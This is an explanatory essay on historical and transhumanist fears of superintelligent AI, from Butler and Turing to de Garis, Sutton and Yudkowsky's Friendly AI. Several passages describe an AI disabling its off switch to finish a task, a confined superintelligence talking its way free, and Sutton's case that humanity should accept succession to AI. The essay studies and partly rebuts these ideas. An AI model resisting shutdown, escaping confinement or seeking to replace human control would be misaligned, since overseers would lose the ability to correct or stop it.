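# The fear of being ruled by superintelligent AI, and whether it helps AI safety

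## What people fear when they fear cleverer machines

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form in the 1960s, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought Good had missed its most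 disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's proviso about docility has since become a field of research called alignment, which tries to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. Many of the first people to worry about alignment were transhumanists, who hold that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. They have an unusual stake in it because they tend to welcome posthumans, beings descended from humans or built by them whose abilities far exceed those of present humans. Vinge expressed some of this hope in his essay. He imagined a universe full of benevolent machine gods who granted every safe wish, and said he might wish to become one of them.

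"Fear of AI" covers at least four fears. Machines might kill people, rule them, or replace humans as the most intelligent beings, whatever else they did. Or they might stay perfectly obedient, and their owners might use them to rule everyone else. Writers often treat these as one fear, but a remedy for one can leave another untouched or make it worse.

### Rule, death and the off switch

In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, wrote to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name "Cellarius." His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, described machines as a new kingdom of life that had developed from the simple lever. Butler argued that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. He wrote that inventors were giving machines more and more power to regulate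 themselves, that this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to people, and that over the ages humans would find themselves "the inferior race."

Butler expected humans to stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans, and thought they would probably be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in their present wild state. He reasoned that machines would look after people much as a farmer looks after stock, because they need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. He saw that this reason would lapse once machines could reproduce without help. Yet he called for "war to the death" against every machine. If people could no longer live without machines, he argued, that only proved that the servitude had begun.

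Some of this is a joke. Butler also wrote that his contemporaries would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines." But his underlying complaint is about subservience, which means living under the direction of a more capable being, whether or not it treats one well. He wanted to fight even though the people in the future he describes are well kept.

Domestication returns a century later in a remark that people still attribute to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." It comes from Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, in a passage about a computer that directs a nation's economy or its nuclear defenses. Darrach reported that such a computer could destroy the social order or humanity if it ever ranked its own efficiency above its ethical obligations.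 Minsky told him that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and would survive "at their sufferance." Life as a pet is the lucky outcome here, and the alternative is extinction, which Butler did not raise. He thought the day when machines could breed without human help was very remote.

The line may not be reliable evidence of what Minsky believed. It comes from Darrach's account of a conversation, and Darrach was not the most careful reporter; elsewhere in the article he calls Alan Turing "Ronald." Minsky also had a reputation for being provocative. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026), the science journalist John Horgan recalls that when he was preparing to visit Minsky in 1993, a former associate told him Minsky tended to say outrageous things. The associate advised Horgan to ask Minsky whether he meant what he said, and to leave it out unless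 he said it three times. Darrach may have quoted Minsky accurately, but there is reason to read the line as a quip rather than a considered forecast.

Vinge wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility." Like Butler, he reasoned from how humans treat animals, but his conclusion was bleaker. A world run by superhuman minds would still use minds of roughly human ability as controllers inside devices or as lesser parts of a larger intellect. A few might only process signals. Others might be very like us, except for a single-minded dedication that would put a person today in a mental hospital. None of them would need to be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing to humans left. The servants' minds would be built to serve, which is different from extinction and not quite what Butler meant by rule. Vinge contrasted this prospect with Good's maxim, "Treat your inferiors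 as you would be treated by your superiors." He found the idea wonderful, but most of his friends did not believe it.

When Darrach suggested simply switching the machine off, Minsky replied that switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defends it is like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians, about three years behind in AI, would then have America at their mercy. Vinge argued that confining a machine might not work either. He compared it to a person imprisoned at home who has only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Minsky's objection applies even to quite stupid machines if enough depends on them, while Vinge's applies only to a superintelligence.

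### Losing first place

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast in May 1951, Alan Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines "subservient," for instance by switching off their power when it mattered, the species would still feel "greatly humbled." Humans would lose rank in this case, even though no one would die or take orders from a machine.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing considered several objections to the idea that machines might think. One, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He observed that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and preferably necessarily superior, because then it is in no danger of losing its "commanding position." He expected this feeling to be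 strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate."

Turing was rejecting the inference from "this would be dreadful" to "this cannot happen," which is bad however dreadful the thing may be, but he was not dismissing the fear itself. In his radio talk a year later, he took the prospect seriously. He said that humans face a similar danger and humiliation from the chance that pigs or rats might one day supersede them, but that nobody worries about this because pigs and rats have shown so little sign of getting cleverer. He considered the danger from machines much closer. He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium, and he called it "certainly something which can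 give us anxiety." Speakers on the subject customarily reassured their audiences that machines could never imitate some particular human trait, but Turing declined to do so.

"Commanding position" can mean the top of a ranking or the seat of power, and later readers have shifted between the two. *Can I Say, Now Machines Can Think?* (Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) interprets the 1950 objection as a fear that thinking machines would dominate humans, then within a few lines discusses which jobs ChatGPT can replace. Turing's own example of the power switch separates the two meanings. A chess grandmaster who always loses to a laptop has lost first place to it but is not ruled by it. The people Darrach met at MIT made the same distinction, telling him that even if no catastrophe occurred, a machine more intelligent than humans would deal "a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth."

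### The hand on the switch

The fourth fear is of the people who control the machines, since even a working off switch needs someone to hold it. The early texts mention this fear mostly in asides. In listing how bad things might get, Vinge repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that, given all that nanotechnology could do, governments might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge recommended software that would help teams think together, but warned that he did not mean it for politics, where such automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules." He also expected truly productive work to be done by a smaller and smaller elite. The machines in these passages have no goals of their own and do what their owners tell them.

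*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), by the journalist Ronald Bailey, makes the point openly in its report on the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. One speaker, the transhumanist James Hughes, suggested that if AI was so dangerous, the world might handle it like nuclear weapons and let only governments own it. Bailey objected that governments could themselves be "superhuman psychopaths" and that their actions accounted for most of the 262 million violent deaths he counted in the twentieth century. A government monopoly looks like a precaution to someone who fears a runaway machine, but it is close to the worst arrangement for someone who fears the machine's owners, and a machine that never disobeys makes it worse. A ruler with such machines needs no soldiers or taxpayers and so has little reason to keep the public content, which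 is the premise of Drexler's joke about unwanted citizens.

### Danger without a wish to rule

The title of Darrach's article refers to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, usually spelled Shakey, which was a wheeled box with a camera, controlled by a computer in the next room. Darrach got gooseflesh as he watched it receive a typed order to push a block off a platform, search several rooms for the platform, push a ramp against it, drive up and push the block off. The scientists called the robot "he." One of them said that when somebody moved the platform and Shakey went looking for it again, that person felt a prickling at the back of the neck on realizing that "you are being hunted by an intelligent machine." Shakey was replanning a route, and seeing it as a hunter is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives or feelings to something that may lack them.

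Whether people fear being ruled or killed by AI, they can easily make the mistake of imagining it with human ambition and spite, because the rulers and killers they know best are human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute that held the 2007 conference, called one form of this mistake the "adversarial attitude," by which he meant treating an AI as one would treat a person suspected of plotting rebellion. Yet a machine could be dangerous without such motives. Darrach himself noted that a computer able to rewrite its own program might override its ethical instructions without any "computer malice."

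A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can have a reason to disable its own off switch. Suppose it chooses whatever course of action makes coffee most likely. It succeeds 90% of the time if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can first disable the switch without making the task harder, its chance rises to 90%. The robot need not hate anyone, want power, or mind being off, except that the coffee would not arrive. The calculation is the same if the goal is tea or a cure for malaria.

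Researchers call that sameness instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it at the 2007 conference. By Bailey's account, he expected self-improving AIs to behave as ultra-rational economic agents with drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity, and thought the drive to acquire could make them dangerous competitors to humans. He proposed trying to teach them the highest human values. The coffee robot acts as it does because it plans far enough ahead to take the switch into account and gives no weight to the wishes of whoever reaches for it. How well that describes real AI systems is disputed.

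### Cause, justification and effect

A fear can have a disreputable origin and still be justified. Someone who dreads dogs because one bit him as a child may be looking at a dog with rabies. What causes people to fear superintelligence, whether the fear is justified, and what effects it has are therefore separate questions. Turing's remark that intellectuals fear for the faculty on which they pride themselves explains the cause. It has no bearing on whether the fear is justified, and Turing himself thought the danger was real. The coffee robot example is relevant to whether the fear is justified, but it doesn't explain why anyone shudders at Shakey.

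Early writers disagreed about what the fear of cleverer machines should or could achieve. Butler wanted it to end in the destruction of every machine. Vinge thought it would make almost no difference. He wrote that even if every government were in "deadly fear" of superhuman intelligence, work toward it would continue, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage in business and war that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Bailey also doubted that anyone could keep the technology out of dangerous hands for good, and concluded that his readers should support the people trying to build a friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one.

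## How transhumanist writers have described the fear

Transhumanists welcome beings cleverer than themselves, and some dismiss the fear of being ruled by them. Others share it, and one predicted that it would start a world war. Several hope to escape it by becoming partly machine. A writer can answer the fear by arguing that posthumans would have no reason or no chance to harm ordinary people. Calling fearful people bigots describes them without answering the fear, because bigots can be right about a danger.

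### The charge of prejudice

The warning transhumanists most often tried to rebut was about genetic engineering. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) proposed an international treaty to ban human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They reasoned that cloning would lead to attempts to make "better" children and that success would produce a new species, whose members would probably see ordinary humans as "inferior, even savages, and fit for slavery or slaughter." Ordinary humans, seeing this coming, might kill the posthumans first. Annas and his colleagues therefore called such experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They had little evidence for how posthumans would behave, citing a series of novels by Nancy Kress and a forecast by the biologist Lee Silver that humanity would split into the "GenRich" and "the naturals." But they also thought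 the danger to the children was reason enough by itself for a ban.

James Hughes (2004), in *Humanism for personhood*, called people who hold such views "human-racists." Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank. He argued that the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience is what matters in a life, and that a person's genome has as little to do with this as sex or race. People who denied rights to women and slaves had also appealed to biology. Hughes wanted to extend rights to all persons, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine." Elon Musk says the Google cofounder Larry Page similarly called him a "speciesist."

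In a later essay, *Beyond The Human Race*, Hughes questioned whether there was a clear boundary to defend. He asked which genes a treaty would protect, since people share most of their genes with other species and many of their ancestors interbred with Neanderthals. He compared people who worry about posthumans to sixteenth-century peasants worrying about "post-monarchists." Most of us are post-monarchists now, and we quarrel about other things. He partly blamed transhumanists, including himself, for encouraging people to imagine a sharp break by talking about posthumans.

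Hughes has a good reply to anyone who thinks posthumans would not deserve rights, but Annas and colleagues worried about whether posthumans would respect everyone else's rights. A being can deserve full rights and still be dangerous, and in their scenario the posthumans behave like racists. The comparison with the peasants comes closer to answering this worry. If people change gradually and in many different ways, two hostile camps may never form. But this argument depends on the newcomers being, in Hughes's words, "us and our children." A machine that a company trains in a data center is neither a modified human nor a human's child, and it need not pass through any intermediate stages.

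The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar defence of transhumanism in *Transhumanism* (2004), replying to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a shared human essence, which enhancement would destroy. Bostrom answered that nobody would deny moral status to a visitor from outer space who had consciousness and moral agency, so rights cannot depend on a specifically human essence. If "essence" just means the capacity for moral agency, he argued, a better memory and a longer life would not remove it. He added that liberal democracies treat people as equal under the law without supposing that they are equally able.

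In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) responded to Annas and colleagues. He pointed out that laws and institutions already stop groups of citizens from enslaving or slaughtering one another, even though some citizens are much stronger or cleverer than others. He also expected a continuum of people with different enhancements rather than a clean split into two species. He observed that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already band together to kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but they do not.

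The example is clever, but tall people don't think of themselves as a nation. They have short relatives and friends, and their height would give them little advantage in battle. The record is much worse where one group had a strong identity and better weapons. *Transhumanism*, *Reason* magazine's defense of the idea against the same critics, admits that it "was usual throughout most of history" for technologically superior groups to wipe out less advanced peoples. It credits liberal institutions with restraining such groups since then, and expects this to continue. But institutions restrain the strong best when the strong still need other people or could not defeat them all at once.

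Some transhumanists conceded that the size of the gap in ability matters. The philosopher Russell Blackford, in IEET's *Proteus, meet Leviathan*, granted that the genocidal conflicts Annas feared might be possible in extreme cases. He thought there was good reason not to let the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people grow too large. He would still have allowed a great deal of enhancement, and he did not think these concerns justified an outright ban on cloning. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of enhanced humans, but it is much less reassuring about superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds human ability.

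### A duty for the builders

In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom treated superintelligence as a special case. The FAQ grew out of discussions in the 1990s, and Bostrom meant it to express a broad consensus, so it is about as close as the movement has come to an official position. One of its questions is whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten unaugmented humans. Most of the answer in the 2003 edition is about enhanced people. Bostrom reused it almost word for word two years later when arguing against Annas, including the example of tall and short people.

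He then considered a being capable of taking over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. He wrote that anyone who set out to create such a being would be obliged to ensure it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He said that a superintelligence should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and that its builders should have to make a strong case, before running it, that doing so would be safer than the alternatives.

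Bostrom took the fear seriously and turned it into a safety requirement, but builders can meet it by showing only that launching is safer than not launching, which is a lower bar than showing that it is safe. Suppose a company thinks its system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a rival will soon launch one with a 20 percent chance. If launching first would stop the rival, the company can pass Bostrom's test with a clearly unsafe system. The rival can make the same argument about the company. Bostrom also did not say who should judge whether the case for launching was strong enough.

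When Bostrom reused the passage in 2005, he dropped the instruction to make friendliness the top goal and wrote instead about a programmer who wants to launch a "purportedly human-friendly superintelligence." The word "purportedly" allows for builders who sincerely but wrongly believe their system is friendly, a possibility the earlier version did not mention. In both versions he said the situation was unlikely to arise soon, though superintelligent machines might raise the concern "in a few decades."

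### One side of a coming war

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis thought the fear would end in violence. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that twenty-first-century politics would revolve around the question of "who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet," and called for a world conference to discuss it. Nearly two decades later, in *The Artilect War*, he predicted that this "species dominance" debate would lead to a war that killed billions of people.

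De Garis uses "artilect," short for "artificial intellect," to mean a machine with godlike intelligence. He expected humanity to split into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and see this as humanity's destiny, almost as a religion. Terrans want to stop them. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. De Garis estimated that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second, and that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰. He expected such storage by about 2020, but no handheld device in 2026 comes anywhere near it. He acknowledged that raw speed would not make a machine intelligent, but his forecast of a war depends less on these figures than on people believing that artilects are coming.

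De Garis gave the Terrans two motives. Their main argument is that artilects might come to see humans as pests and exterminate them. Under the heading "Fear of Difference," he also described their horror at the thought of their own children becoming artilects, and so "utterly alien to them." A person could have either fear without the other. For example, someone could admire artilects and still expect to be killed by them.

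Threatened with extermination, the Terrans consider striking first. They can defeat the Cosmists while both sides are human, but it will be too late once artilects or advanced Cyborgs exist. De Garis wrote that Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions. If a strike killed five million people and was certain to prevent artilects, it would save lives on average as long as artilects would otherwise have had more than about a 1 in 1,600 chance (5 million ÷ 8 billion) of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Many people who worry about AI would put the risk far higher.

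But the Cosmists can follow the same reasoning, and de Garis expected them to arm themselves and hit back. A strike that set off a war killing four billion people would be justified on these terms only if the chance of extermination were above 50 percent. His forecast of billions of deaths therefore undermines much of the Terrans' case for attacking, though they might still attack if they underestimated the response.

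De Garis had little evidence for the scale of the war. He drew a curve through the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and extended it to the late twenty-first century. He relied on votes taken at the end of his talks to show how divided people would be. He asked audiences whether humanity should build "these godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. The votes usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40.

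These votes are weak evidence of how the public would divide. People who come to a talk about artilects are unlikely to be typical, and they voted just after hearing de Garis describe the stakes in his own terms. He gave no dates, places or numbers of voters. He also made them choose yes or no, though he had noticed that most people, like himself, were highly ambivalent. Even a firm "no" doesn't show that the voter would be willing to kill someone over the issue.

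De Garis thought the danger the Terrans saw was real, and he did not try to talk them out of their fear. But he thought the fear was also dangerous, because in the war he described, humans could kill one another by the billion before any artilect had harmed anyone. Annas and colleagues had also imagined ordinary humans striking first, but they concluded that the world needed a treaty to keep posthumans from ever existing. De Garis treated the building of artilects as close to inevitable, and he ended by asking philosophers to take up the subject.

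### Joining the machines or giving way to them

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*, has long predicted that people will merge with their machines, adding computing power to their brains until most of their thinking is no longer biological. Merging could relieve the fear, because humans wouldn't fall behind the most intelligent beings if they became those beings themselves. Some of de Garis's Cyborgs hope merging would also prevent the war.

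Merging would work only if people could do it fast enough to keep up with machines, which don't have to accommodate a brain. It also wouldn't help those who refused, who would live among posthumans, much as Annas and colleagues feared. Nor is it clear how much control the original person would keep. By de Garis's figures, if someone connected their brain to one of his handheld devices, the original brain would do only about one part in 10²⁴ of their processing. De Garis expected Terrans to see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and his figures give that view some support.

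The roboticist Hans Moravec was more willing to let the machines take over. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the future much as children do. Hal Finney (1997) compared this outlook with de Garis's in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, posted to the Extropians mailing list, where many early transhumanists met. De Garis thought the Cosmists would flee into space to build artilects and the Terrans would pursue them, intending to destroy them. Moravec suggested a temporary peace, in which AIs in space might leave Earth alone while their skills matured.

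A critic in *The New Atlantis* complained that in forecasts like these "invention has become the mother of necessity," and that people were supposed to drown their doubts about their own powerlessness in pride. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, comes from academic computer science rather than the transhumanist movement, but he makes a similar case for succession. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure."

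He laid out the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He said people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or strangers to be horrified by, and he encouraged people to think positively.

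The fourth step is roughly what frightened people fear. Sutton agrees with their forecast but asks them to feel differently about it. Patel accepted all four steps but did not think that kinship settled the matter. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who controls governments or atom bombs anyway. But people with no say in who rules them can still care very much who it is. Sutton also thought the present state of the world was "pretty bad" and warned against feeling entitled to a good future just because "we are here first." When Patel suggested trying to give AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton added that any change should be voluntary, though it's hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable.

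Sutton has attacked the fear more directly elsewhere. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports his remarks at a conference in Edmonton, where he said that calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals were "eerily similar" to arguments for controlling people. He said that fear drove both. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he told an audience in Shanghai that public fear of AI came partly from AI becoming so politicized. Perhaps it did, but a precaution motivated by fear, such as installing a smoke alarm, can still be worth taking.

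Sutton wants to replace control with "decentralized cooperation," in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said in Toronto in 2023 that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that humans already manage to live together with conflicting goals. He did not think systems like self-driving vehicles needed such freedom. His proposal tries to address the fear, since machines that gain from cooperating have less reason to dominate. But cooperation usually lasts because each side has something the other wants and cannot take. If Sutton's fourth step is right, one side will eventually hold most of the resources and power, and may no longer need the other.

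*Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, distinguishes two meanings of "succession", a future that humans no longer steer and one in which there are no humans left, only AIs whose experiences matter instead. Sutton's four steps, if sound, support a prediction of the first but do not show that the second would be good. Some readers of the essay thought its author had dismissed that possibility too quickly, and one felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of posthuman AIs. Bostrom took a more conventional view in the FAQ, writing that people are not disposable and that transhumanists want to give existing humans the option of becoming posthuman, not replace them with something better.

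In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit suggests that succession appeals to people because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and it hurts less if they can see humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may well be true of some people, but it isn't an argument against succession, just as the label "human-racist" isn't an argument for it.

### What the fear leaves out

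In his 2023 article *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*, Max More, a philosopher who helped found modern transhumanism, objects that people who dwell on the dangers of AI lose sight of what it could do for them. David Wood, another transhumanist, replied in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More had left out the most promising course. More's article seemed to offer a choice between stopping AI out of fear and hurrying toward its benefits. Wood compared this to travelers who see a beautiful valley beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a safe place to build a bridge.

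They also disagreed about the odds. More borrowed a list of eight conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan and suggested that all of them must hold before AI threatens humanity's existence. The AI must have real intelligence, for example, and be uncontrollable, unique and deceptive. If each condition has a 50 percent chance, multiplying the probabilities gives about a 0.4 percent chance that all eight hold. Wood objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, such as through design flaws, hacking or unforeseen interactions with other AIs, so one should add the probabilities instead. Four independent routes to disaster with a 5 percent chance each give a total risk of about 19 percent.

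To estimate the total risk, one multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each route to disaster, then combines the risks from the different routes. More's list describes only one route, and not all of its conditions are necessary even there. For instance, an AI need not be unique to be dangerous. The conditions also tend to go together, since an AI that is very intelligent and deceptive is more likely to be uncontrollable. If each condition had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of meeting them all would be about 17 percent, more than 40 times the first figure. I chose the inputs to both calculations for illustration, so neither result is an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

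 The result depends almost entirely on the numbers one puts in.

More's point about benefits is strongest for aging. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate in January 2026 in which he argued that everyone alive is dying and that advanced AI could help. The FAQ puts the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of them as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would still save lives on average if the delay cut the risk of AI killing all eight billion people by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The benefits are a good reason to avoid delays that don't improve safety, but they can't show that caution is a mistake without an estimate of how much it reduces the risk.

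Wood thought regulators should make a similar distinction. More had complained that precautionary rules keep people from learning by trial and error. Wood agreed that trial and error makes sense when mistakes are local, because people can recover from them. He wanted a different approach where a mistake could ruin everything, since nobody would be left to learn from it.

The other speakers at the 2026 debate included Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Transhumanist FAQ* lists all three, along with More, among the early contributors, but they no longer agree. Yudkowsky said that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, while others stressed the danger of not building it and preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards. The Human+ AI Project, which hosted the debate, accuses Yudkowsky on its website of treating speculation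 as prediction. In 2001, Yudkowsky had himself warned people not to treat AI as an enemy in advance.

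## Yudkowsky's case against the adversarial attitude

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky had helped found, released his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for building an AI that would be good for people. Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean an advanced AI that wants good outcomes for humans, rather than one that people force to serve them. Because he expected AIs to improve far beyond human ability, perhaps quickly, he ruled out any design that relied on the AI being dim or misinformed, and thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. The AI would therefore have to behave well of its own accord.

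People kept asking Yudkowsky what would happen if the AI decided to do something that only a human would want to do. He answered that natural selection gave people their urges to hit back, put themselves first, think well of themselves and resent low status. A designed mind has none of these urges unless somebody adds them. He therefore argued that people who prepare for a machine rebellion are preparing for the wrong failure.

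### A punch in the nose

A person who is punched in the nose feels a rush of adrenaline and clenches their fists before they have had time to think. Yudkowsky argued that a young AI would have no such reflex and might conclude only that it shouldn't stand in that spot again. A slightly more experienced AI might ask whether the punch served some purpose, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

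Once the AI works out that the person meant to do damage, it has three ways to prevent another punch. It can avoid the blow, change the person's decision, or find out why the person wanted to hit it and deal with that. The benefit of hitting back is less obvious, because on its face it only damages somebody else. To see how hitting back could prevent another punch, the AI must first understand that the attacker is after the AI itself, not its memory chips or the traffic system it runs. It must also understand that the two of them are temporarily like opponents in a chess game, and that people are less likely to throw a punch if they expect one in return. Humans are born with reflexes that make them hit back without any of this reasoning.

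A clever enough AI could still conclude that hitting back is useful, but it would then do so only when this served its other goals. Some people objected that the AI would turn this policy into a reflex to save time. Yudkowsky replied that human neurons fire about 200 times a second, so people have to prepare their reactions in advance, while a processor running at two billion ticks a second has time to think it through each time. A reflex might save the AI a millisecond, but it would sometimes make the AI hit back when this ruined what it was trying to achieve.

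Yudkowsky used retaliation as his worked example, but he thought the same reasoning applied to any human drive that people expect to find in machines. If a behavior is sometimes useful, an AI has a reason to do it at those times, but that doesn't give it a standing desire to do it.

### Nobody at the center

Yudkowsky wrote that if you pointed at such an AI and said "Look at that!", it would spin around to see what was behind it. He meant that the AI might care a great deal about the people around it but would not count itself among the things it valued. If asked about its own welfare, a young AI would reply, "The welfare of what?", while an older one would understand the question but still not find it persuasive.

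Yudkowsky found that readers had great trouble accepting that an AI could lack selfishness, because they pictured an unselfish human, who has interests and overrides them. In his view, an AI doesn't start out selfish, so nobody has to remove its selfishness. If he was right, fears of a slave revolt are misplaced, because the AI has no selfish interests to suppress. He agreed that keeping a truly selfish mind enslaved would be untenable, especially if it could rewrite itself.

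The coffee robot that disables its own off switch is a problem for this argument because it protects itself without being selfish. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He granted that what people would call an AI's own interests amounts to power, which is usually, though not always, useful for helping people. Whether an AI wants power for its own sake or only as a means matters when keeping power conflicts with helping people. An AI that protects itself only to help people will let them switch it off when that helps them more. But this is reassuring only if the AI's final goal is the right one, since a robot that guards its off switch so it can make coffee is just as hard to turn off as a selfish one.

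Yudkowsky wanted AIs to have a friendship with humans that would outlast its usefulness to them, and thought programmers would have to build it in deliberately. Some people hoped instead that AIs would treat humans well if humans treated them well first. Yudkowsky thought any intelligent agent would discover the value of alliances, whether it wanted to help people, build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. It would keep them for as long as the people around it had something it wanted or could hurt it. Good relations with an AI of roughly human ability therefore reveal very little about its aims, and its reason for being friendly disappears once it can do without people.

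He gave a similar explanation of why rulers so often believe that they rule for everyone's good. Imagine four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe of hunter-gatherers:

- The first says frankly that he wants the perks, and nobody has any reason to support him.
- The second honestly promises to do about as well as anyone else, which is a poor campaign promise.
- The third sincerely and wrongly believes he will be far better than the others.
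- The fourth wants the perks and lies about how good she will be, but people have evolved to detect lies.

The third candidate wins, so selection favors people who honestly overrate themselves. Yudkowsky argued that an AI without this history is as likely to slant its beliefs in favor of a tadpole in a puddle as in its own favor. He then conceded that a malfunction would more often involve a bias toward something inside the AI, such as its internal signal of success, than toward a tadpole. The story of the four candidates is only a plausible mechanism, and he offered no data to show that self-flattery evolved this way.

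Yudkowsky explained resentment by the same tribal politics, which decided who got food and mates. People, unlike AIs, evolved to notice exploitation, resent low status and replace the chief when they could. He thought an AI whose Friendliness had failed might well do things people would call hostile, possibly including trying to exterminate humanity. But it would not first grow resentful or make speeches about how humanity's time was over. He was arguing against this picture of the danger, and said plainly that he did not mean there was nothing to worry about.

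### Two ways to grant a wish badly

Yudkowsky found the adversarial attitude even among people who were fond of AIs. Some thought of AIs as slaves and feared revolt, others as allies and feared betrayal, and others as friends and wondered whether the friendship would last. All of them were imagining a relationship with another human, which he believed Hollywood had trained them to do.

Many of their worries resembled old stories about djinns and pacts with the Devil, in which someone asks for everlasting life and spends it toiling in hell. Yudkowsky pictured a wish as a region containing every interpretation of its words. Interpretations near the middle fit the spirit of the wish, and those at the edges fit only the letter. He described two ways of ending up at an edge. In the "diabolic" version, the servant has wishes of its own that lead it to an interpretation the master will hate. In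 the "golemic" version, named after the artificial servant of legend, the servant can't tell why one interpretation is better than another, so it picks a bad one more or less at random. He borrowed his golems from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, where they dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are paper-thin.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic and cares only about keeping it moving. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad," rather than a fanatic who valued traffic above human life. Someone on guard against rebellion could search this system for disloyalty and find none.

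Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to draft wishes for an AI like contracts, with a clause for every trick you can think of, as people who expect a devil tend to do. When you decide to cross the street, you don't worry that you will take "crossing" to mean paving it over or going back and forth for the rest of your life, because minds interpret their own wishes quite reliably. He wanted an AI that would arrive at the same wish as its makers for the same reasons, so that nobody would need to write the contract.

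### Safeguards that the machine would want

Yudkowsky called his aim "unity of will." The programmer works out what makes an order seem like a good idea and builds that into the AI instead of giving the order. He wanted the AI to agree with an idealized, altruistic human rather than copy its programmers' opinions, so that it could correct their moral mistakes. He thought this would take a sympathy with the machine that nobody can feel toward a suspected traitor, and he admitted that it sounded "a little mystical." He joked that a programmer who started to think in terms of "controlling" the AI should lose their license.

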